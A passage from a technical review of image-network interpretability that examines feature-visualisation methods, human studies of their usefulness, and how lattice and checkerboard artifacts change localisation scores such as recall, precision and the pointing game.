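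The Fourier parametrisation used by Olah and colleagues stores the image as a sum of waves and scales them so that fine waves change more slowly than coarse ones. The two-pixel gradient (2, 1) is an average of 1.5 plus a deviation of ±0.5. Suppose the software stores the deviation as a number that it multiplies by ¼ to make the image. The chain rule then divides the deviation's gradient by 4, and converting the step back to pixels divides it by 4 again, so the deviation shrinks by a factor of 16. A plain gradient step therefore changes the pixels by (1.53, 1.47) instead of (2, 1), in units of the step size.

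This scaling makes the lattice grow more slowly but doesn't rule out any image, including those with a lattice, so the best image stays the same. However, the optimisation can stop at many different images, and the scaling can affect which one it reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their method only speeds up the optimisation or also steers it towards different images.

All of these remedies restrict or favour certain images before the network has any influence, so they partly determine what the viewer sees. Olah and colleagues describe a spectrum from unrestricted optimisation, which produces mostly noise, to optimisation with a strong model of natural images, which produces realistic images but makes it unclear which parts come from the network under study. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, try to show the different kinds of picture that excite a unit by grouping photographs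 that excite it and starting each optimisation from the average of 15 similar ones. They take the coherent scenes in the results as evidence that networks learn the global structure of objects, but the average photograph already supplies a layout of colours, even though the optimisation often replaces the details.

### Matching the statistics of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further towards realism and doesn't maximise activity at all. It changes an image until the distribution of activity in each channel matches that for a set of real photographs, normally 50 from the relevant class. For an inner neuron, it uses the image patches that excite the neuron most and weights the activity by its relevance to that neuron, calculated with layer-wise relevance propagation.

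The method compares distributions by sorting the values in each channel. Suppose a channel has the values 5, 4, 0 and 6 at four positions of the synthetic image and 0, 6, 1 and 0 in a photograph. In increasing order, the values are 0, 4, 5, 6 and 0, 0, 1, 6. The method leaves the 6 unchanged and pushes the 4 towards 0 and the 5 towards 1. An image full of ostrich heads has high activity at too many positions, so the optimisation removes most of the heads unless the photographs also contain many.

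Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with the Fourier method, MACO and DeepInversion. MACO fixes the strength of each wave at its value in a typical image and optimises only its phase, while DeepInversion also matches statistics of the network's activity. They made images for ImageNet classes from ResNet50, then counted how often ResNet50 and CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions, recognised the intended class.

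| Images | Recognised by ResNet50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.30% | 6.73% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.90% |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% |
| VITAL with 20 unrelated photographs in the reference set | 99.93% | 47.30% |
| Real photographs | not applicable | 69.11% |

ResNet50 recognises surprisingly few of the Fourier images, given that they were optimised to raise its own score for the class. This may be because the software optimised random crops of each image, while the test presumably used the whole image.

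The row with unrelated photographs directly supports the objection. Contaminating the reference set lowered CLIP's recognition by 19 percentage points, but ResNet50 still recognised almost every image. The network under study was the same in both cases, so the loss of clarity came from the photographs. For the same reason, a VITAL image may contain only one lighthouse because the reference photographs had one each, so it does not show that the network prefers one.

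In the main human evaluation, 58 people rated from 1 to 5 how well images matched a class name, and how well images for inner neurons matched patches that excite the neuron. They also described images in their own words, and software measured how similar each description was to the class name. VITAL did best in all three tasks, and its median similarity in the description task was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods.

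These results show that people can recognise what VITAL images depict. They are weaker evidence that the images represent the network faithfully, particularly in the second part, where participants compared each image with the kind of patches whose statistics it was optimised to match. Görgün and colleagues also report failures, including distorted animals and scenes with complicated layouts.

### Sparse features in a diffusion model

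Szokalski and Modrzejewski applied activation maximisation to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates a picture by removing noise over many steps. Because a single channel often responds to several unrelated things, they compared raw channels with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

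The study used one layer, tuned the method on the first 30 channels and the first 30 sparse features, and ran five random seeds for each. Images optimised for raw channel 25 contained mixtures of fur, eyes, noses and paws, and the pictures that activated it showed dogs, cats and bears. Images optimised for sparse feature 9984 consistently contained strokes running from the upper left to the lower right. The pictures that activated it had no object in common, but all were composed along that diagonal. Here the optimised images suggested an explanation that was hard to find from the examples alone.

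The method depended heavily on the starting image. Every channel and feature tested gave only high-frequency noise when the optimisation started from random noise. The successful runs started from a picture that the diffusion model had generated while the software amplified the feature being visualised. One set of results for another feature, which usually gave human figures, was plain and resembled the starting picture.

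The remedies also changed what the images appeared to depict. Without random shifts, rotations and resizing, the images for raw channels had dense, repeating artifacts. Mild transformations reduced these, while strong ones washed out the structure. For sparse feature 14, strong transformations replaced a muddy texture resembling a crowd with clear cables, as did a penalty on extreme values. Szokalski and Modrzejewski prefer the cables because cables also appear in pictures that activate the feature, and they suggest that the remedies helped the optimisation escape an uninformative solution. That is plausible, but they needed the example pictures to choose between the two readings, and someone who had seen only one of the optimised images would have had no reason to suspect the other reading.

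The researchers judged the results only by eye and chose the settings that made them look best. The strongest images also took the features well outside their normal range. Feature 9984 reached 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in ordinary use.

### Whether the images help people predict a unit's behaviour

If an optimised image shows what causes a unit to respond, it should help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes the unit's response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) with 323 people recruited online, using channels from GoogLeNet and the visualisation method of Olah and colleagues.

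In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images for a channel and two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the channel. A 90-by-90-pixel square covered a different part of each copy. The researchers had placed one square where it reduced the channel's activity most and the other where it left the activity highest. The participant had to choose the copy that activated the channel more strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

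| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs that activate the channel strongly | 67% |
| Both kinds | 67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% |
| None | 60% |

The optimised images improved accuracy by only 7 percentage points, and photographs helped just as much. Always choosing the copy in which the square covered the less varied area was right 63% of the time. The two lead researchers, who also took the test, did little better than the other participants. Results differed greatly between channels. Squares of a fixed size can only test coarse predictions. Zimmermann and colleagues used the channel objective, but they did not test whether repetition in the images affected people's answers.

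Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether optimised images have to reflect a network's ordinary behaviour. They showed that someone able to modify a network can make its optimised images show almost anything while hardly changing its performance on photographs. They then compared the activity that optimised images and photographs of each class produced in every layer of an unmodified GoogLeNet. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the activity for an optimised "cat" image differed from that for cat photographs about as much as the activity for photographs of other classes did. The similarity increased only in the last third.

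Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing where a function is largest and smallest, and its values there, is not generally enough to predict it elsewhere. For example, one unit might respond in proportion to the amount of fur in a picture and another only when fur fills the whole frame. The same image would excite both most strongly, but they would respond very differently to a photograph of a cat on a sofa. The proof rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible function, so it doesn't mean that the optimised images mislead in most cases. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these images to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods.

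VITAL addresses part of this criticism. Its images for five dog breeds produced activity near the end of ResNet50 that clustered with the activity for real photographs of the same breeds, while activity for the Fourier images formed one tight cluster far from any photograph's. But VITAL optimises its images to match real activity, so the layer-by-layer comparison would be a less independent test of them than of earlier images.

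Görgün and colleagues also repeated the covering experiment with 42 people and nine inner neurons of ResNet50. Participants were right 95.24% of the time with VITAL, 88.89% with MACO and 87.30% with the Fourier method. With three answers per person for each method, these percentages correspond to 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, so VITAL's lead over MACO would be eight answers. The questions also seem to have been easier than in the 2021 experiment, where participants were right only 67% of the time with the Fourier method. The results don't include a group that saw no images or a group that saw only photographs. A comparison with the photograph-only group would matter most for VITAL, because it builds its images from the statistics of photographs that people could look at directly.

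## How artifacts change recall, precision and error rates

Besides asking people to use visualisations, researchers score them automatically by treating each one as an object detector and comparing its bright areas with objects that people have marked in the photographs. Lattices and repeated spots can raise or lower the score, depending on the scoring rule.

### Scoring a visualisation as a detector

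The usual procedure chooses a threshold and calls every pixel above it bright. The marked object supplies a mask, the set of pixels that belong to it. Let TP (true positives) be the number of bright pixels inside the mask, FP (false positives) the number of bright pixels outside it, and FN (false negatives) the number of mask pixels that are not bright. Then

recall = TP / (TP + FN),

precision = TP / (TP + FP),

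intersection over union = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

Recall is the share of the object that the visualisation covers, and precision is the share of the bright pixels that lie on the object. Intersection over union, or overlap, falls when the visualisation misses object pixels or brightens background ones. Per-pixel accuracy also counts dark background pixels as correct.

Two other rules ignore how much of the object is bright. An object-hit rule counts the object as found if any bright pixel falls inside the mask. A pointing test considers only the brightest pixel in the map, and the pointing error is the share of cases in which that pixel falls outside the object.

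All these scores describe the visualisation. They can differ widely from the network's classification error, which is the share of photographs it labels wrongly. Changing how a map is drawn, thresholded or blurred cannot change the classification error, because the network produces its label before the backward pass begins. Redesigning the network's strides or padding can change both the visualisation scores and the classification error.

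A correct visualisation can score zero when the network's answer is wrong. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) describe a network that was asked the colour of a yellow ball and answered "brown". It appears to have relied on a brown cylinder instead. Every heatmap they tested scored 0 against the ball's mask, although a heatmap that highlighted the cylinder would have explained the mistake. They therefore compare methods only on questions that the network answered correctly.

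### One lattice under several rules

Suppose a map of 224 × 224 pixels is blank except for a lattice of single bright pixels, spaced 8 apart in each direction. It has 28 × 28 = 784 bright pixels. The object is a square of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and 16 of the bright pixels fall inside it.

Recall is 100% if an object counts as found when any spot lands on it. The same would be true of any square object at least 8 pixels wide, anywhere in any photograph, because no such square fits between the spots. Recall measured by pixel is 16 ÷ 1,024, or 1.6%.

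If each spot is widened to fill its 8 by 8 cell, the spots cover the whole image, so recall by pixel rises to 100% while precision stays at 2.0%. That figure is the object's share of the image, 1,024 ÷ 50,176, which is the precision to expect from any map unrelated to the object. Blurring a map or enlarging a coarse one can widen spots in a similar way.

The table adds an empty map and a map in which the unit responds to the object alone but the strides let the response through only at the 16 lattice positions.

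| Map | Recall | Precision | Overlap | Per-pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice over the whole image | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 96.5% |
| The same, with spots widened | 100% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Lattice inside the object only | 1.6% | 100% | 1.6% | 98.0% |
| The same, with spots widened | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Empty map | 0% | undefined | 0% | 98.0% |

A lattice can lower precision by putting spots outside the object and lower recall by leaving gaps inside it. Widening the spots fills the gaps but also enlarges the false spots. Per-pixel accuracy is nearly useless for an object this small, since a blank image scores 98%.

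A lattice usually appears alongside some real response. Suppose each of the object's 1,024 pixels has the value 1 and the 768 spots outside it have the value 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 removes the lattice, and every score is perfect. With a threshold of 0.2, all 768 spots remain, and precision and overlap both fall to 1,024 ÷ 1,792, or 57%.

A lattice that looks faint to a viewer does more damage to the score if the software draws the smallest box around all the bright pixels. At the lower threshold, this box stretches from the first spot to the last and measures 217 by 217 pixels, so its overlap with the object is only 2.2%.

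### How many mistakes is a repeated spot?

Precision can also be calculated from detections instead of pixels, but the result then depends on what counts as one detection. The next table compares five counting rules on the same lattice. The fourth rule divides the image into 49 blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, one of which coincides with the object, and merges the spots in each block into one detection.

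| Counting rule | True detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every spot counts | 16 | 768 | 2.0% |
| The object counts once, every outside spot counts | 1 | 768 | 0.13% |
| Extra spots on the object also count as false | 1 | 783 | 0.13% |
| Spots in the same block merge | 1 | 48 | 2.0% |
| Identical false spots count once | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The number of false detections falls from 768 to 1 without any change to the map.

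Young, Andrews and colleagues (2020) use a rule of the last kind in *Learning Latent Causal Structures with a Redundant Input Neural Network*. They trained networks on simulated data with a known causal structure, then converted each hidden node's influence on the outputs into a pattern of 16 values. A pattern counted as correct if it matched a true pattern in at least 15 of its 16 values, and repeated false patterns counted only once. One network found 4 of the 7 true hidden patterns and produced 3 distinct false ones, so its precision was 4 ÷ (4 + 3) = 0.57 and its recall was 4 ÷ 7, also 0.57. If each false pattern had appeared ten times and every copy had counted, precision would have been 4 ÷ 34, or 0.12.

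The rule suits their purpose of finding out which patterns a network had learned, because a wrong pattern repeated ten times is still only one wrong pattern. It would suit a heatmap less well, because a viewer has to decide separately whether each of the 768 spots marks something in the photograph. A study that reports precision for images with repeated spots should state its rule, and preferably give the result with and without merging.

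### Baselines that separate the lattice from the response

A score for a deconvolution image needs to be compared with the scores of maps that cannot contain information about the object.

The most direct comparison is with a lattice on its own. It should have the same spacing and brightness as the lattice in the real map and go through the same blurring, thresholding and merging. If it scores as well as the real map, the real map's score is not evidence of a response to the object.

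Shifting a map changes only its position. In the example with the faint lattice, shifting the map 64 pixels sideways and wrapping pixels around at the edges lines the lattice up with itself, because 64 is a multiple of its 8-pixel spacing. The response to the object moves away. At the lower threshold, overlap drops from 57% to 0.6%, so it depended on the response. Recall by object hit stays at 100%, which shows that this score came entirely from the lattice.

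The third baseline is a blob in the centre of the image. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a map that is brighter there for any reason will often overlap the subject. This may raise the score of a visualisation for a unit with a limited field of view, but it doesn't help a lattice spread evenly over the image.

### Overlap after segmentation

Mahendran and Vedaldi included a central blob when they measured overlap on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-marked foreground objects. They started each backward pass from the highest class score, took the largest magnitude among each pixel's three colour channels, and gave the resulting map to GrabCut, a program that starts from a rough guess at the object and refines its outline using the photograph's colours.

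| Map given to GrabCut | Overlap, AlexNet | Per-pixel accuracy, AlexNet | Overlap, VGG16 | Per-pixel accuracy, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.1 | 82.8 | 56.3 | 82.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.6 | 82.3 | 56.3 | 83.3 |
| Deconvnet | 48.3 | 75.9 | 48.2 | 76.5 |
| Fixed central blob (no network) | 46.3 | 79.0 | 46.3 | 79.0 |

The deconvnet's overlap was 48.3%, only 2 percentage points higher than that of the blob, a shape that ignores the photograph. Its per-pixel accuracy was 3 percentage points lower. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the deconvnet did no better than the blob, which fits their observation that its images respond almost uniformly across the photograph.

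The scores measure the map and GrabCut together. GrabCut greatly improved even the blob's results, and it seemed to work better with diffuse maps than with sharp ones, whose bright outlines can leave holes in the segmented object. This may explain why guided backpropagation did no better than the gradient, despite its much sharper images. GrabCut also makes the experiment a poor test of lattices, because it uses outlines in the photograph's colours and could discard isolated spots or fill the gaps between them. The final overlap would not show which had happened.

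### The pointing game

A pointing test needs less processing. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the version known as the pointing game. The researcher picks an object category present in the photograph, makes a map for that category, and scores a hit if the map's highest point lies on any marked object of that kind. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over categories. The category comes from the photograph's labels, not the network's prediction, so the score doesn't measure classification accuracy.

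The difficult cases in the table are those where the objects of the named category fill less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. VOC07 and COCO are collections of labelled photographs, and CNN-S is an improved version of AlexNet.

| Map | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5% | 42.6% | 27.7% | 19.4% |
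| Deconvnet, CNN-S | 73.1% | 45.9% | 36.4% | 28.4% |
| Deconvnet, VGG16 | 75.5% | 52.8% | 38.6% | 30.8% |
| Deconvnet, GoogLeNet | 74.3% | 49.4% | 35.7% | 27.9% |
| Gradient, CNN-S | 78.6% | 59.8% | 38.7% | 30.1% |
| Gradient, VGG16 | 76.0% | 56.8% | 37.1% | 30.7% |
| Gradient, GoogLeNet | 79.3% | 61.4% | 42.6% | 36.3% |

Always pointing at the centre finds the object in 69.5% of the VOC07 cases, so the deconvnet's 73% to 76% is an improvement of only 4 to 6 points. On COCO, where the centre is a much worse guess, the improvement is 8 to 11 points. Zhang and colleagues used a later, improved version of the deconvnet, so the original procedure might have scored lower.

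One scoring detail that affects a lattice is the tolerance of 15 pixels around each object, added to be fair to methods with coarse maps. If this extends the 32-pixel square on every side, the target becomes 62 by 62 pixels and contains between 49 and 64 of the lattice's 784 spots instead of 16. The spots are all equally bright, so with ties broken at random the chance of a hit rises from 2% to between 6% and 8%.

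The second is a blur, which they applied to the gradient and deconvnet maps because it slightly improved the scores. Its width σ was 2% of the image's longer side, or about 4.5 pixels for a 224-pixel square. A Gaussian blur multiplies the amplitude of a wave that repeats every p pixels by exp(−2π²σ²/p²), which leaves 0.2% of the amplitude at a period of 8 pixels, 21% at 16 and 68% at 32. The published scores therefore come from maps in which the finer lattices had almost vanished but the coarsest could still move the highest point.

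Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the fine lattices mattered little here. They stopped the backward pass through GoogLeNet at intermediate layers, where the maps were 56 or 14 positions across, and took the highest point there. Stopping early avoids the lattices that strides in lower layers would add. On the difficult VOC07 cases, accuracy varied little between these two layers. The deconvnet and the gradient stopped producing meaningful maps only at a still higher layer, where the maps were 7 positions across.

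The signal shared by all backward passes through a network seems to matter much more. Zhang and colleagues removed some of it by subtracting a second deconvnet map, and Gu and colleagues later used subtraction with LRP. Zhang and colleagues produced the second map from an artificial output, such as "non-elephant" for "elephant", by reversing the sign of all its incoming weights. They scaled both maps to the same total before subtracting. Accuracy on the difficult VOC07 cases rose from 49.4% to 67.7%. The shared signal should include much of any lattice, but also copied outlines and responses to other objects, so the 18-point gain reflects all of these together.

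The ranking of methods also depends on the task. In another test, Zhang and colleagues drew a box around the bright part of each map and counted an error if the overlap between this box and the main object's box was below 0.5. On about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the deconvnet and the gradient both had an error rate of 41.6%, although the gradient had scored much higher at pointing with the same network. Their own contrastive method, which was the best at pointing, had an error rate of 57.0% because it tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object.

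They tuned each method's threshold on separate photographs, testing values from 0 to 10 times the map's average. For the small object with the faint lattice, the average is 0.025, so even the highest threshold, 0.25, would keep every spot. The average is higher for the large objects common in ImageNet, so a suitable threshold could remove the lattice. The 41.6% is difficult to interpret because the box test has no central or whole-image baseline. A box around nearly the whole photograph would pass whenever the object's own box filled about half the photograph.

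### Scenes in which the background is irrelevant

Marked objects in photographs are an imperfect standard, because a classifier may legitimately use the background. If a network recognises cows partly by their pasture, a map that correctly highlights the grass would get a lower localisation score. Arras and colleagues avoid most of this problem with CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes. Each scene shows 3 to 10 simple solids on a plain grey surface and comes with questions such as "What is the material of the large ball?" Their network correctly answered 98.2% of 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object.

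Mass accuracy and rank accuracy both score maps without a fixed threshold. Mass accuracy is the total brightness inside the mask divided by the total brightness of the map. Rank accuracy is the share of the K brightest pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. Because the number of selected pixels equals the size of the mask, rank accuracy is both the precision and the recall at that cut-off.

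When the 16-spot lattice is confined to the object, its mass accuracy is 100% because none of its brightness falls outside. Its rank accuracy is only about 3.5% if ties are broken at random, because dark pixels from anywhere in the image fill the other 1,008 top-ranked places. For the lattice that covers the whole image, both scores are 2%.

| Method | Mass, target object | Rank, target object | Mass, all objects | Rank, all objects |
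|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform map (expected) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

The values in the first row follow from the size of the masks. The target object covers 428 of 16,384 pixels on average, and all the objects together cover 2,654. The deconvnet did better than a uniform map, but it put 71% of its brightness on the background, which holds almost no information beyond the objects' shadows. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, mass accuracy rose to 0.42 for the deconvnet and 0.76 for guided backpropagation.

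Strides alone cannot explain the deconvnet's low score. The network's four convolutional layers all have 3 by 3 filters and a stride of 2, which produces uneven overlap. Every method in the table passes back through these layers, yet layer-wise relevance propagation reached 0.85. The large difference between the deconvnet and guided backpropagation suggests that the cause is the ReLU mask, which guided backpropagation uses and the deconvnet does not. Differences in how the two methods treat a lattice could also contribute, but the benchmark doesn't include a lattice-only map to test this.

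Arras and colleagues tested each ReLU rule both throughout the network and in the convolutional layers only. The deconvnet's 0.18 is the better of its two scores and comes from the second version, in which the upper layers use the true gradient. With its own rule throughout, its accuracy was near zero. Guided backpropagation scored about 0.10 higher with its rule throughout than with it in the convolutional layers only.

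About four-fifths of the brightness that guided backpropagation put on objects fell on the target, which makes up only a sixth of the objects' area. This high score seems to conflict with the finding that the method's images hardly depend on the chosen class. Arras and colleagues take such results as a reason to doubt earlier tests that altered the network's weights. But they always started the backward pass from the network's own answer. The question changes which units in the upper layers are active, so the ReLU masks can direct the signal to the right object whichever answer the user selects. Starting from a wrong answer to the same question would show whether the choice of output matters.

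### Combining the colour channels

The scores require a single positive value per pixel. Arras and colleagues tested ten ways of combining the three colour values and report each method's score with the combination that worked best for it. For rank accuracy, taking the largest magnitude was best for every method that has colour channels. For mass accuracy, summing the squares of the three values was best, though for the deconvnet negative values were first set to zero.

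Squaring the pixel values can change mass accuracy a great deal without changing how the pixels rank. In the earlier example, with 1s on the object and 768 spots of 0.3 outside, mass accuracy is 1,024 ÷ 1,254, or 82%. Squaring shrinks each spot to 0.09 and raises mass accuracy to 94%. If the spots had the value 3 instead, squaring would lower it from 31% to 13%. Squaring therefore hides a faint lattice and exaggerates a strong one, while rank accuracy stays the same in both cases.

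The signs of a pixel's colour values also matter when software combines them. Values of 3, −3 and 0 cancel out if the software adds them, but count as 3 if it takes the largest magnitude. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that averaging over the colours gave worse pointing scores than taking the maximum, for both the gradient and the deconvnet. Neither group gives the scores for each alternative, so the size of the effect on deconvolution images is unknown. Arras and colleagues chose the combination and the ReLU variant using the same benchmark on which they report results, so their figures show what each method can achieve rather than what a user should expect from default settings.

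### Blocks from a coarse map

Class activation maps enlarged from 7 by 7 cells have a similar problem because each cell becomes a 32-pixel block. If the 32-pixel object from the earlier example exactly fills one cell, lighting that cell gives perfect precision and recall. If the object lies half a cell further down and to the right, it straddles four cells. Lighting all four gives 25% precision, and lighting only one gives 25% precision and 25% recall. Smooth enlargement softens the block edges but can't restore the lost detail.

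*Does Explainability Transfer?* scored such maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs using the pointing game, with boxes around the objects. It also measured the share of each map's total brightness inside the object's exact outline, which is the same calculation as mass accuracy. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM, a class activation method, on five transformers whose last feature map is 7 by 7.

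| Network | Highest point inside the box | Brightness inside the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.18 |

The perfect pointing scores are less impressive than they look, because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average and a random point lands inside a box 61% of the time. By the stricter measure, 40% of the brightness falls outside the object even in the best map.

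Part of the drop from 1.00 to 0.51 comes from the change of measure, not from the blocks. The second measure uses an exact outline instead of a box and the entire map instead of its highest point, so most maps would score lower on it even without blocks. On ResNet-50, ordinary gradient maps, which have full resolution, fell from 0.82 to 0.44. Blocks also don't guarantee a high pointing score, since all five networks have the same grid and their scores range from 0.55 to 1.00. The paper attributes EfficientViT's poor results to the way that network spreads information across the image. One could isolate the effect of the blocks by reducing a full-resolution map to 7 by 7, enlarging it again, and scoring both versions against the same outlines.

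The paper did not test the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. No study described here measures how much of a localisation score comes from a lattice, either for those methods or for the gradient. The published baselines are centres, blobs and random maps, none of which has a lattice's regular spacing. Insertion and deletion scores would also need a lattice baseline, because a lattice determines the order in which pixels are added or removed.

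## Telling an artifact from a fact about the network

A lattice pattern in a visualisation can accurately reflect how the network treats pixels even when it distorts the visualisation's score. Several research groups have interpreted such patterns as evidence about the network itself, with varying success.

### Aliasing in AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus used the deconvnet to look for faults in AlexNet. They found that its first-layer filters detected very fine and very coarse patterns, but few in between. The images for its second layer contained aliasing, which they attributed to the first layer's stride of 4. When they reduced the first layer's filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and its stride to 2, the aliasing disappeared.

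Classification also improved. Top-1 error is the share of photographs whose correct class is not the network's first choice, and top-5 error is the share whose correct class is not among its first five. Both figures come from the ImageNet validation set.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as its designers reported it | 40.7% | 18.2% |
| AlexNet, as Zeiler and Fergus rebuilt it | 40.5% | 18.1% |
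| Revised network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

A stride of 4 can cause aliasing in the forward pass. If a filter's response rises and falls every 5 pixels, a layer that computes it only at every fourth pixel produces values that seem to rise and fall every 20 pixels. A stride of 2 samples the response often enough to preserve the true spacing.

The second-layer images are weaker evidence of aliasing in the forward pass than they seem. The deconvnet produces them by passing activations back through the first layer's transposed convolution, which adds its own lattice. The smaller stride makes that lattice finer and fainter, so the images would probably have looked cleaner even if that aliasing had not mattered.

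The error rates don't depend on the backward pass, so they are good evidence that the revised network is better, but they don't show that less aliasing made it better, because filter width and stride changed together. Unlike AlexNet, the revised network also used a stride of 2 in the second layer and full connections in the third to fifth layers. AlexNet's connections there were sparse because its designers had split it across two graphics processors.

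The revision also delayed the shrinking of the image more than it reduced it. AlexNet shrinks the image by a factor of 4 in its first convolution and 2 in its first pooling layer. The revised network shrinks it by 2 in each of these layers and by another 2 in its second convolution, so after the second convolution both networks have shrunk it by a factor of 8. The deconvnet images suggested a useful change but didn't establish why it worked. To isolate the cause, one could train four networks, one for each combination of old or new filter widths and old or new strides, and keep them otherwise as similar as possible.

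### Pixels that ResNet-50 seems to ignore

Palacio, Folz and colleagues (2018), in *What do Deep Networks Like to See?*, drew a stronger conclusion from a checkerboard pattern. They trained an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses a picture and whose decoder reconstructs it, on about 92 million photographs. They then placed it in front of a classifier with fixed weights and adjusted only the decoder, to make the classifier more accurate. After this adjustment, the decoder should keep the information the classifier uses and can discard the rest.

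ResNet-50 classified 74.02% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 71.19% on the autoencoder's first reconstructions and rose to 74.94% after the adjustment. The adjusted reconstructions for ResNet-50 and AlexNet had a checkerboard pattern across the whole picture that was much the same for every photograph. Palacio and colleagues concluded that most classifiers use only a small part of their input, and that ResNet can use 10% of it or less.

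The 10% figure seems to be a ratio of accuracies, not a count of pixels. When Palacio and colleagues gave VGG16 the reconstructions made for ResNet-50, its accuracy was 7.10%, about a tenth of its usual 71.35%. But Inception v3, another image classifier, scored 72.49% on the same reconstructions, compared with 77.12% on the original photographs, which would be surprising if the reconstructions held only a tenth of the useful information. VGG16's accuracy may have fallen simply because the checkerboard disrupts it.

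In *Could Deconv-Checkerboard-Artefacts explain this?*, a discussion on the forum of the teaching organisation fast.ai, a participant proposed a simpler explanation. The gradients that adjust the decoder pass backwards through the classifier's strided convolutions, and *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* had shown that this can produce a lattice. The pattern was also most visible for the two networks with large strided filters in their first layer.

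Palacio replied in the discussion and in a blog post, also called *What do Deep Networks Like to See?* (2018). The decoder enlarges its maps by unpooling, not by transposed convolution. It produced no checkerboard before the adjustment, and almost none when adjusted for VGG16 or Inception v3. Palacio accepted that backpropagation through the classifier could cause the pattern, but pointed out that Inception v3 also has strided filters. The participant guessed that the parallel branches in Inception v3 weaken the effect.

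Palacio's comparison suggests that the decoder's design alone is unlikely to cause the lattice and points to the classifier, as the participant had argued. The two positions are compatible, because a lattice in a true gradient means that the classifier really is more sensitive to some pixels than to others. It remains unclear how much of the photograph the classifier doesn't use.

Palacio correctly argues that a pixel with the same value in every reconstruction carries no information about the photograph. But a decoder can also add a fixed pattern without erasing information. If a pixel has the values 30 and 90 in two photographs, adding 50 gives 80 and 140, and the difference is still 60. Palacio and colleagues measured how well the pixel values in one reconstruction predict those in the reconstruction of a different photograph. An added pattern would raise that measure just as a constant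 pixel would.

A more direct test would be to overwrite the supposedly ignored pixels in the original photographs and measure ResNet-50's accuracy. The network's first layer covers each pixel away from the edges at least nine times, so it skips none of those pixels. The accuracy gained by adjusting the decoder doesn't settle the question either. Vitalab's *What do Deep Networks Like to See?* (2018), a review of the work, attributes most of the gain to the autoencoder's extra parameters, and Palacio agrees that the decoder is responsible.

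### Padding that causes missed detections

The clearest case of a pattern that matters comes from the forward pass, where a visualisation method cannot have created it. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan et al., 2020) investigated a traffic-light detector that found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next, although the light was plainly visible and had barely moved.

An image made entirely of zeros contains nothing to detect, so the detector's feature maps for it should have been uniform. Instead, they had lines along the borders, which grew thicker in deeper layers. Zero padding caused these lines. Once a layer has added its biases, even a blank image produces nonzero values, and the next filter responds to the border of zeros around them as it would to an edge.

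The lines lowered the traffic-light score in a band near the top of the picture. A clearly visible light there scored only 7%, but moving the scene up or down restored a high score. Alsallakh and colleagues then retrained the detector with mirror padding, which fills the border with reflected values. Its average precision, which combines precision and recall over many thresholds, rose from 49.58% to 57%, where a detection counted as correct only if it overlapped the marked box by at least half.

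Padding can also affect the trained weights. An image 224 pixels wide, padded with one column of zeros on each side, has 226 columns. A filter of width 3 and stride 2 covers only the first 225, so it includes the zeros on the left but not those on the right. Similarly, it includes the zeros at the top but not those at the bottom. In ResNets trained on images of this size, the average filters in some layers near the strided convolutions were lopsided. Enlarging the images to 225 pixels made the padding used by the filters equal on all sides. The filters became much more symmetrical, and ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.65% to 76.01%.

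The lopsided filters are learned, but they also result from the architecture. Randomising the weights would remove them, so a pattern that disappears under randomisation does not necessarily correspond to anything in the photographs.

Repeated spots can also reflect a network's real activity. Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues, in *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, placed one small shape on a constant background and gave the image to a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. One layer responded in nine evenly spaced places. The spacing matched the layer's dilation, which is the distance between neighbouring weights in its spread-out filters. A 3 by 3 filter has nine weights, and each can overlap the shape at a different filter position, producing a separate response. Nine spots in a visualisation of this layer could therefore accurately show its activity.

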